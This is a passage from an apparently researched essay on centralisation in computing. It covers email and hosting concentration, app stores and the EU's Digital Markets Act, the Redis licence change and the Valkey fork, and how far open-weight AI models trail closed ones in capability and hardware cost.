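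Other researchers have measured the two companies' shares in different ways. In *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020), Jukka Ruohonen counted any domain with at least one MX record at either company. UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?* gives shares for June 2021. The newest counts are in *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), for which Park, Nam and colleagues scanned mail servers to test their encryption.

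| Date of data | Source | Google | Microsoft | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Ruohonen | – | – | about 24% |
| June 2021 | UC San Diego | 28.5% | 10.8% | 39.3% |
| July 2026 | Berezin | 21.8% | 16.8% | 38.6% |
| August–September 2026 | Park and colleagues | about 29% | 20–22% | about 50% |

The last row is higher mainly because it covers only the 508,116 domains whose servers completed an encrypted connection in all three scans. Divided by all 666,181 domains with a valid MX record, the same counts give Google about 22% and Microsoft 15–17%, close to Berezin's figures. The two companies' current shares are therefore fairly certain, but the growth in their combined share since 2021 is less clear.

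Counting domains also gives a family's domain the same weight as a bank's. RIPE, a forum for network operators, has published a warning that MX records do not show how much people use each provider. Validity, which sells services to email marketers, estimates in its *2025 Email Deliverability Benchmark* (2025) that Gmail has almost half of the world's consumer mailboxes.

Messages may also pass through other companies on the way. Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, traced 105 million emails that crossed at least one intermediate server before reaching customers of a Chinese provider in 2024. Microsoft handled about 70% of them. The sample leaves out mail that went directly from one server to another, so it overstates Microsoft's role in email as a whole. But it shows that an organisation can run its own receiving server and still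 depend on Microsoft for mail sent to it.

Such concentration lets one company's decision protect or expose many people. Park and colleagues tested whether mail servers accept encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. About a third of the domains accepted it, and Google's servers accounted for 87% of those. Fewer than 850 domains that ran their own servers accepted it. Microsoft's servers did not accept it, and NIST, the American standards institute that had approved the underlying method in 2024, relied on them for its domain.

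### Why an open protocol was not enough

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023) mainly argues that an open protocol lets people run their own servers but doesn't make it worth their trouble. It was published as RFC 9518, in the series that also contains the internet's technical standards. Nottingham calls a function centralised when a single organisation or small group has exclusive power to observe it, control it or extract rent from it. He thinks open standards are necessary to prevent this, but that most of the causes are economic or legal, and that standards bodies have no power over those causes and cannot make companies use a standard.

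His example is XMPP, a chat protocol meant to work like email, letting people on different services write to each other. Some services do connect this way, but the operators of many of the largest kept their users inside a single service by declining to connect, much as Bell had done.

Different email providers can still exchange messages, and the main pressure to centralise came from spam. Receiving servers have to filter out unwanted messages, and senders have to meet increasingly complicated requirements to prove that they are genuine, so organisations have a reason to hand the work to specialists. Large providers also write their own filtering rules. If Google treats mail from a small server as spam, the server's users lose contact with a large share of their correspondents, whereas Google's users would hardly notice if the small server blocked them. Nottingham notes that the small operator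 has little recourse.

Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article that Google usually marks his messages as spam and Microsoft's Hotmail tells him he is on a block list. Berezin replied that Microsoft keeps such a list internally and has a form for requesting removal, but sometimes sends a standard reply or none. Small servers do send spam, often because someone has broken into them, so a filter cannot simply trust them. But the provider has a conflict of interest, because it is judging a potential alternative to its own service.

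The largest providers can also set rules for everyone else. Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders in 2024, including a DMARC record, which tells receivers what to do with messages that fail a check on the sender's identity. Berezin finds a clear jump in the number of domains publishing these records. Fewer than half of those domains tell receivers to quarantine or reject such messages, so many senders seem to have done only what they needed to get their mail accepted.

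### Web hosting and the value of a domain name

Anyone can still set up a website without permission, but small sites benefit from hiring a company with servers around the world. The company keeps copies of their pages close to visitors and absorbs attacks that would overwhelm a single server. Nottingham observes that it can do this for a fraction of what it would cost the site's owner.

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, looked up the internet addresses of a million popular domains in February 2026. Of the addresses whose owner they could identify, 40.0% belonged to Cloudflare and 16.9% to Amazon, and the top five companies together had 63.5%. A site with several addresses counts several times, so these are not shares of websites or visitors. Cloudflare had 14.5% of the addresses among the thousand most popular domains and 37.6% across the full million,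 probably because less popular sites use its free and cheap plans.

Those plans switch on Cloudflare's detection of automated visitors by default. When Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites with automated browsers, 37% of the sites on Cloudflare's network blocked at least one of their four browser set-ups. People who use AI agents on the web may face the same problem. Cloudflare's customers can change this setting, but many small sites will keep the default. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) found that a single policy change at Cloudflare had moved about 17 million domains to Google's cloud, making Google the largest host in the study's data.

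Even so, a site's owner who controls its domain name can move to another host, and visitors will find the site at the same address. Similarly, a company that uses its own domain for email can move from Google to a smaller provider without telling its customers. A person with a gmail.com address can't take it to another provider, because Google owns the domain. Organisations usually own a domain and ordinary people usually don't, so open protocols preserved more bargaining power for organisations.

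### Cloud storage and app stores

People's files moved to company servers after their email did. In the 1990s a family kept its letters and photographs on a disk at home, where a broken machine could destroy them. Files in cloud storage survive a lost phone and appear on every device, so most people had good reason to accept the change. But the provider can raise the price or close the account, and moving years of photographs and shared documents to a competitor takes time. Nottingham counts such difficulty in switching among the main conditions for centralisation.

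iPhone owners had less freedom than PC owners to choose which programs they installed. Apple opened the iPhone's App Store in 2008 and made it the only ordinary way to install a program on the phone. Apple reviewed every app and took a standard 30% of digital sales. Users got a simple way to pay and some protection from malicious programs. But a developer whose app Apple rejected could not give it directly to iPhone owners who wanted it, as Netscape had done with its browser for PC owners in 1994.

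Users moved one at a time to services that worked better for them, and only later had reason to notice how hard it was to leave. This happened without any ban on personal mail servers or home storage. The early internet adopters whom Schneier called "the quick" could still run their own servers, but most people had never wanted to.

### What courts and regulators have reopened

American courts have been reluctant to break up the companies that own these chokepoints. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but cancelled an order to split the company. A later settlement required Microsoft to share technical information and stop punishing PC makers that promoted rival software. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised web search refused to make it sell its browser, Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts for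 distributing its search engine and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Two months later another judge rejected the government's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

The European Union went further with the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Since March 2024 it has imposed duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need to reach customers. For example, they must let people choose a default browser, and Apple must allow other app stores on the iPhone. *First bloom*, a report by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, says Europeans can now make contactless payments on an iPhone without Apple Pay, open a Google account without a Gmail address, and use another service to exchange messages with WhatsApp users. WhatsApp therefore has to provide the kind of connection that XMPP left optional for each operator.

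Some users took up the new choices. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *How is the DMA reshaping Big Tech's grip on the internet?*, report that EU downloads of the browsers Brave and Opera rose by 250%. Both browsers started with small shares, so these increases do not show that Google or Apple lost many users.

App stores provide the clearest test of whether a chokepoint has reopened. After the Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for stopping developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere, Apple agreed to new terms for the whole EU from 1 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*, gives the rates:

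| How an iPhone developer in the EU sells | Apple's standard commission |
|---|---|
| Through the App Store, with Apple's payment system | 26% |
| Through the App Store, with another payment system in the app | 20% |
| Through the App Store, with a link to a website for payment | 15% |
| Through a rival app store or the web | 5% |

Smaller developers pay less on most of these routes. On a €10 purchase with Apple's own payment system, the standard commission falls from €3 to €2.60. A developer who leaves the App Store still owes Apple 50 cents, plus whatever the rival store charges, whereas a PC developer who sells a program from a website owes Microsoft nothing. The DMA has reopened a way round Apple's store, but Apple can still charge developers for using it.

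Rival app stores have also been slow to make a difference. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) counted their launch as a success, while Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* called the results mixed despite developers' interest. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted gatekeepers banned from pre-installing their own apps, but the Commission thought a ban premature. BEUC says large companies too often circumvent the rules.

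On 8 July, Apple lost a court challenge to how the DMA applies to its phone system and App Store, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). Two weeks later, the EU fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers on its Play Store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The law also has drawbacks for users. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) notes that it became a consumer issue when Apple delayed its AI version of Siri.

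### Whether AI will follow the personal computer

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) argues that AI today resembles the mainframe era and will probably move towards personal devices, as computing did. Phones and laptops increasingly contain processors designed for running AI models, and small models are becoming more capable. Ahn expects companies to keep training large models centrally, while each person's device adapts a model to its owner's habits and files without that data having to leave it. He hopes this will also make AI more varied. If every investment firm used the same model, one flaw could lead them all to make the same mistake.

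Ahn's history stops too early. After computing power moved from mainframes to personal computers, much of people's mail, files and software moved back to large companies' machines. This precedent suggests people will own capable devices and still depend on central services. The variety he hopes for may also be limited, because thousands of personal versions of one centrally trained model could share its flaws.

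Ahn and Barak can both be right about hardware costs. An early PC did not have to match a mainframe, because VisiCalc needed only enough power for an accountant's sums. Finding a clause in a lease is a similar task, and models that can do it run on ever cheaper machines. The comparison fails, and Barak's worry applies, when a person has to compete with a company that uses the best model available, because the cost of building that model is rising.

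Sharing hardware also saves more money with AI than it did with spreadsheets. Someone who runs a model at home for half an hour a day leaves their hardware idle about 98% of the time. A data centre can serve other customers in those hours. It can also process many people's requests each time a chip reads the model's weights from memory, whereas a home machine does that reading for one person. The same economies of scale that drew websites to Cloudflare therefore favour hosted AI, even when anyone may download the model.

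Updates are a bigger problem for the comparison. A downloaded model keeps working, as an old spreadsheet program does, but it lacks information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. On the PC, small groups of outsiders could write the next important program. Bill Gates and Paul Allen needed only one borrowed machine, a computer at Harvard, to write their first product for the Altair. Training a new frontier model requires a data centre, so users of open-weight models must wait for a large organisation to release one.

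Whether data favours AI companies or local models depends on where people keep it. VisiCalc's publisher did not improve the program by looking at customers' spreadsheets, but Nottingham warns that a central provider can use data from its service to make improvements that competitors cannot. An AI company can do this with its users' requests. A local model, however, can read private files without sending them to anyone. This is more of an advantage for documents on a laptop's disk than for those in Google's or Microsoft's cloud, which the provider's own assistant can reach most easily.

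A personal assistant on a phone also needs the cooperation of whoever controls the operating system. Google's assistant, Gemini, could use Android functions that competing assistants could not, such as starting at a spoken command and working in the background. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open these functions to competitors, according to *Apples Schicksal* (Schwarzenbach, 2026). Google objected, and the order does not bind it outside the EU.

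## Open-source software and the cloud companies

The Android functions that the European Commission ordered Google to open run on Linux, an operating system core that no single company owns. Thousands of programmers wrote it, and anyone may copy, change or sell it without asking. Open-source software resembles a downloaded AI model more closely than radio or the telephone does, because nobody can take back the copies. People have used it for about 40 years, long enough to see who gained from it.

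### Licences, copyleft and forks

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. Companies that sell software usually keep the source code secret and ship only a version that computers can run, which is very hard to change. Richard Stallman, a programmer who founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985, objected that whoever controls a program can control its users, an argument that Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI* retells. He wanted every user to be free to run, study, change and share a program. *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again* (2026) quotes his explanation that he meant free as in speech, "not free as in beer".

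A free or open-source licence grants these permissions to everyone in advance. Permissive licences, such as BSD and Apache, require little more than keeping the copyright notice, so a company can build the code into a product and keep its own changes secret. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code under the same licence. Linux uses the best-known of these, the GPL. Copyleft concerns permission, not price. Anyone may sell a copy of Linux, but the seller cannot stop the buyer from giving copies away. *Will the AI revolution be democratized?* (Davis, 2026) mistakenly describes copyleft as a guarantee that software stays free of charge.

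The GPL's source-sharing condition applies when someone distributes a copy of the program. A company that runs a modified version on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet doesn't distribute a copy, so it can keep its changes private. The AGPL, a stricter licence, requires the company to offer those customers its modified source code.

Programmers who dislike where a project is going can copy the code and start a rival version, known as a fork. They then have to persuade others to work on it. David Wheeler, quoted in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), compares a fork to a vote of no confidence in a parliament. LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, began as a fork.

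### Whether the movement freed users

Some leading programmers adopted the term "open source" in 1998, partly to get away from Stallman's politics. They wanted to sell the idea to Fortune 500 companies instead of relying on grassroots persuasion, according to *What is open source?*. At first, "open source" and "free software" referred to the same programs. But Benjamin Mako Hill argued in a 2018 talk, summarised on the blog Pluralistic, that people who wanted better code and people who wanted human freedom then made different choices about each new technology.

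*The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) argues that the open-source software movement failed in its original aim of freeing computer users and freed developers instead. Kelkar sees sharing source code as a means that people can use for very different ends, and he does not accuse anyone of betrayal. Early mainframe customers often received source code from the manufacturer because they had to write their own programs, and AT&T licensed its Unix operating system to university laboratories for as little as $150. These users were programmers, so the freedom to change code was useful to nearly all of them. In response to the computer scientist Ben Recht, who wants researchers to build AI outside the large laboratories, Kelkar warns that supporters of open-weight models also share a means without agreeing on whom they want to free.

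The example of Linux mostly supports Kelkar's view. Linux runs the vast majority of the world's web servers, and programmers who build on it can change whatever they like. *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, an essay by a former employee of the Linux company Red Hat, says the largest fortunes went to companies such as Google, Amazon, Facebook and Netflix, which no longer had to rent an operating system on someone else's terms. The essay adds that millions of smaller businesses gained too, because they could try out an idea before they could afford a software contract. But Amazon's use of Linux does not let its shoppers change anything about the site.

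Android, which runs on four billion smartphones, is stronger evidence for his view. Google publishes Android's core code, and phone makers may fork it. But Google keeps its app store and many functions that apps rely on out of the open code. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion, partly for requiring phone makers that wanted the store to promise not to sell any phone with an unapproved version of Android. These contracts made forks commercially hopeless for most manufacturers.

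The Firefox browser is a better case for the movement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that one company tried to own "the front door to the web" and that an open community prevented it. Mozilla makes Firefox, so this is its own version of events, but much of it is true. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had over 90% of browser use when Firefox appeared in 2004, and within about five years Firefox had almost a third. Its users did not need to read any code. When Google later changed Chrome's rules for add-ons, which disabled a popular ad blocker, users could install Firefox and keep the blocker. Firefox now has only a few per cent of browser use, and most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine.

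Kelkar is right that few people ever used the freedom to change code, but he understates what everyone else gained when programmers used it on their behalf. With Firefox, they gained the power to switch to another browser that anyone could install.

AI could make the freedom to change code more useful. Davis expects plumbers and coffee-shop owners to create their own software by describing it to a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code, though he notes that Anthropic depends on deals with Google and Amazon. Users could have such a tool alter LibreOffice on their laptops, but not Gmail, because Gmail's code stays on Google's servers.

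### Redis and Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory instead of on a disk, so other programs can fetch it quickly. A shop's website might use it to store what each visitor has put in the basket. Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer, released it in 2009 under the BSD licence, and a company now also called Redis grew up around it. In 2013 Amazon began selling Redis as a managed service, in which Amazon installs, repairs and backs up the database. The licence let Amazon do this without paying anyone.

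Redis changed its database's licence on 20 March 2024. Redis (2024) complained that most commercial sales of the database went through the largest cloud providers, which profited from the company's investment. From version 7.4, anyone using the code had to accept one of two new licences. One forbids selling the software as a managed service, while the other, the SSPL, allows it only if the seller publishes the source code of the entire service, including its monitoring and backup software. The law firm Goodwin (2024) points out that this burden often leads providers to seek a commercial licence instead. Foster notes that the company had promised in 2018 to keep Redis under the BSD licence.

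The change could not apply to versions the company had already released. FOSS Force recounts that the company's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, told a reporter he would not be surprised if Amazon sponsored a fork. Eight days after the change, the Linux Foundation (2024), a non-profit that hosts software projects, announced a fork called Valkey. It started from Redis 7.2.4 and had the support of Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. One of its founders, Madelyn Olson, had helped to lead the development of Redis while working for Amazon.

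Foster counted the people who made at least five changes to the code of each project:

| Employer | Redis, year before the change | Redis, six months after | Valkey, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Other organisations | 12 | 0 | 29 |

Eighteen of Valkey's 29 contributors had worked on Redis before. The counts also weaken the complaint that cloud companies gave nothing back. In the year before the licence change, the 12 outside contributors, some of them at Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, made 54% of all changes to Redis, while the company's own staff made 28%. The staff wrote 80% of the added lines, although a few very large changes inflate that figure. In *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), Foster and Matt Germonprez studied this dispute and two similar ones, and found that companies used accusations of freeriding to justify changing the rules on their own.

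In May 2025 the company added the AGPL as a third licence option, which made Redis open source again. Trollope (2025) wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the earlier licence change "achieved our goal", because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt relations with the community. Sanfilippo, who had rejoined the company, wrote on his blog, antirez, that programmers had never accepted the SSPL as an open licence.

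It is doubtful that such changes increase revenue. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined four listed software companies that had moved away from open-source licences, and found that their revenue grew at about the same rate afterwards. Redis, which is private, was not included. The sample is small, and the companies might have done worse without the change. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that a stricter licence can win back revenue from the cloud companies.

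### Who can afford a fork

Valkey had over 700 contributors by the time Redis returned to open source, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*. Pham's *ValkeyConf 2026* (2026) reported in October 2026 that Valkey had had its most active quarter yet. The programmer Drew DeVault started a second fork, Redict, in March 2024 under a copyleft licence, hoping to gather former Redis users into a community that no company could lead. According to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026), he ended it in November 2026 because too few people had joined, and advised its users to move to Valkey. DeVault blamed Valkey's success and Redis's return to copyleft. He still advises against using Redis, because its contributors must sign an agreement that he thinks could let the company change the licence again.

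Everyone had the same legal right to fork Redis, but maintaining a fork takes a lot of work. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) reports that Valkey published five security warnings in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, because AI has made bugs easy to find. In one fortnight, three researchers independently reported the same bug. A handful of maintainers have to reproduce each reported bug, judge how serious it is, write a fix and release it for every supported version. Companies can pay people to do this. Thirteen of the 29 regular contributors in Foster's count worked for Amazon.

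Amazon had already shown that it could fork a program it had hardly helped to write. Elastic's employees were making over 95% of the additions to the code of its search software, Elasticsearch, when the company changed the software's licence in 2021. Amazon forked the program as OpenSearch within ten weeks, and a few Amazon employees wrote 80% of the additions to OpenSearch in its first year. Amazon controlled OpenSearch until it handed the project to the Linux Foundation in 2024.

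### Why hosting earned the money

A business could always download Redis for free, but it then needed a machine to run it on, regular updates, backups and someone to fix it at any hour. Cloud companies already did this work for thousands of customers. They often ran a customer's other programs in the same data centre, so the database responded faster and the customer paid a single bill.

The company that wrote much of Redis was at a disadvantage because it had to cover development costs as well as hosting. Suppose, for illustration, that hosting Redis costs $80 a month per customer and the company spends another $20 per customer on development. It must charge $100 to break even, while a cloud provider that only copies the code can charge $90 and make a profit. Amazon paid for some of the development, so the real gap was smaller. The company could have closed it only by refusing others permission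 to use the code, but the BSD licence had already granted that permission. The GPL would not have helped, because its requirement to share source code applies only to those who distribute copies, which a host does not do.

Bell had to stop the independent telephone companies from growing, but a cloud host gains when the free product grows, since every new program that uses Redis creates another possible customer for a managed version. Spreading faster therefore doesn't protect open-source software from this form of capture. Linux in the cloud, Catalini's example of an open network that won in the end, also benefited the cloud companies.

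Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, argues more broadly in a text from the AI Now Institute that openness does not challenge concentration in distribution, economies of scale, established reach or the power to set standards. She is largely right about Redis, but open-source software has sometimes limited who can set standards. In the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft each hoped to dominate both web browsers and the servers that send out pages. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* recounts how the open-source Apache server, which programmers could extend without anyone's permission, became by far the most popular one within a few years. No company could then charge everyone who wanted to publish a website.

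### Who received the value

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School paper by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that rewriting all the widely used open-source programs once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The estimates draw on one dataset of open-source code inside companies' products and another of code on companies' websites, as The Decoder explains. The paper concludes, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that firms "would need to spend 3.5 times more on software" without open-source software.

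The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, probably overstates what companies would pay because it assumes that each would write its own replacement for open-source software. Without a free database, most companies would buy one from a supplier that spread the cost over many customers, as Microsoft did with Windows. The figure also doesn't measure revenue or profit.

The estimate is also designed to measure value to companies. Some of that value must have reached ordinary people through cheaper products and free services, but the estimate does not measure how much, or what the programmers earned. About 5% of developers produced 93% of the value on the first measure and 96% on the second, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. *Open Source Power* endorses an essay by Erlend Sogge Heggen, who argues that open source has moved wealth and power upwards from its contributors. His argument fits unpaid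 volunteers better than Valkey's contributors, many of whom work for the companies that profit.

Free software did not prevent concentration. Davis notes that the seven largest American technology companies grew from 12.5% of the value of the S&P 500 share index in 2016 to a third. This growth had many causes, and free software also helped smaller competitors. But the large companies had the data centres and customers to benefit most from it.

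### What an irrevocable licence protects

The licence did protect Redis users from the company that owned the name. Anyone may use, repair or build on version 7.2.4 indefinitely, and this right made Valkey possible. The threat of a fork also gives users some bargaining power with a project's owner. Both Elastic and Redis restored an open-source licence within four years of dropping one.

No licence obliges anyone to write the next version, fix the next security hole or supply a machine to run the software. This leaves much to the cloud companies, as the US government platform Cloud.gov shows. According to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026), the platform stopped offering new Redis databases on 4 November 2026 and told federal agencies to move existing ones to Valkey by 15 January 2027 because it wanted licence terms it could rely on. Administrators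 can upgrade a database in place, and Amazon hosts it before and after the move.

The agencies could at least move Valkey to another host. People whose records are in those databases can't do this, because the licence gives rights to anyone who has a copy of the program but not to the people whose data it stores.

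## Open-weight models: how good they are and who can run them

Valkey does the same work as the database it replaced and runs on almost any computer. By contrast, the best open-weight AI models trail the best closed models by several months and need far more memory than a laptop has. Permission to download them is therefore much more useful to people who have the hardware to run them.

### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

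Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online, where anyone could copy them. In July Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

Llama 2 was far behind the closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares models from each period on the tests that mattered at the time. It sets the best result on each test to 100 and averages each model's results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and the largest Llama 2 averaged 39.9. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. That December, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-4o.

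By then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. It released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and investors sold AI shares heavily. An updated R1 reached o1-preview's level that May, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

AI companies then turned to agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. Cloutier and colleagues date this period from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed 4.8 months later. They conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period as in the one before.

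This counts only the time needed to match the first model of a period, and the closed companies keep releasing new models during that time. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after it. Epoch AI scores K2.6 at about 152 on its index, Opus 4.7 at 156 and GPT-5.5 at 158.

Kimi K3 followed in July. It beat Claude Fable 5 in SemiAnalysis's tests, though the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, the field that Meta opened. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from 2025 and 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the tenth is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

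### Four measures of the gap

Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the test is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. This method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from enough other models link them. By this measure, the best open models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. The individual scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5.

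METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data for its September 2026 report and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can manage tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one can manage tasks of about seven hours.

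Mozilla concludes that for tasks under eight hours "either model does the job". This is too generous, because a model still fails half the time on tasks at the limit METR measures. Mozilla also uses a simplified version of METR's method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so the method may not suit newer models well.

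The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index by averaging nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In late October it replaced several of them, so 60% of the index now rests on questions or answers that the company keeps private. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 scored 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap grew from 3 points to 12 within days, although neither model had changed.

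Developers can more easily train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test than a private one, which probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, likewise puts the lag at 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. But the new index also contains harder science and knowledge questions, on which open models are particularly weak. K3.1 Pro solved 34% of the tasks in a test of scientific research, compared with 63% for the leader, though it came first on one coding test.

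Because the Intelligence Index changes so much between versions, Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to measure each open model's lag at release. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out.

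| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lag is shortest on the day of a release and grows by a day each day until the next one. If Moonshot released a model every three months, each 64 days behind on arrival, the average lag would be about 110 days. So Raschka's figures and Mozilla's four months differ less than they seem to.

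### Is the gap closing?

The gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a calculation from June 2026, puts the lag at nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 and 2–3.5 months for more recent models. In *Prediction* (2026), the AI company Doubleword extrapolated a similar trend and predicted that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind.

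There is only weak evidence that open-weight models have moved further towards the frontier over the past year. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at three months in October 2025, and its newer estimate is four months. Raschka's table doesn't show a steady fall in the lag either, since Llama 3.1 was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as K3.1 Pro is now.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays at three months, if closed models improve faster than before. This may be happening. Five days after the weights of K3.1 Pro came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the Intelligence Index according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The gap between open and closed models was 12 points in October and is now about 19.

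The lag also depends on the task. In computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months. A person who wants help with a tax form may not notice a gap.

All these measures compare open models with closed ones the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. If Anthropic still waits that long, K3.1 Pro is about 207 days, or nearly seven months, behind the models Anthropic's own staff can use.

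Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too, so the two companies may be closer than that. But the distribution of power depends more on what outsiders can get. Anthropic can use its own unreleased models, while a small firm is limited to those Moonshot has released.

### The memory that a trillion weights need

To produce text at a useful speed, a computer has to hold a model's weights in memory. Suppose that a model has one trillion weights, also called parameters. Developers often keep weights at 16 bits each, but they can round them to four bits with a modest loss of quality. Eight bits make a byte, so the memory needed is

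1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 GB

The model also needs working memory for the conversation, and longer text takes more of it. An ordinary laptop has 16 GB of memory, about a thirtieth of what the weights alone require. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion weights and would need 550 GB at four bits per weight. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion and would need 1,400 GB.

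These models use only some of their weights for each token. They divide many of the weights into groups called experts and choose a few groups each time. K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights per token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Using only a few experts at a time saves arithmetic but very little memory, because the next token may need different ones.

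A laptop could in principle keep the weights on its drive and fetch them as needed. Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, which take up 27.5 GB at four bits each. A fast drive reads about 5 GB a second, so each token would take more than five seconds, and a 300-token answer would take almost half an hour.

A few home machines come close to having enough memory. In March 2025 Apple began selling a Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB for $9,499. A model of exactly one trillion weights would leave only 12 GB for the conversation and every other program. Ergo would fit only with a second machine or with heavier rounding, which lowers quality further.

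The other option is to rent. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of memory, enough for Ergo. At an illustrative cloud price of $3 an hour per chip, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. At the same price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost about $140,000 a month. A hospital group might pay this to keep patients' records under its own control, but hardly any household could afford it.

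Most people who use a large open model therefore pay a company that runs it for many customers at once. In October 2026, Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens sent to K3.1 Pro and $10 per million it produced. Someone who sends two million tokens a month and receives 200,000 would pay $6. At that rate, a $9,499 computer would take more than 130 years to pay for itself, before counting electricity, and would run a weaker model. People who buy one must therefore value privacy or independence, or enjoy running models as a hobby.

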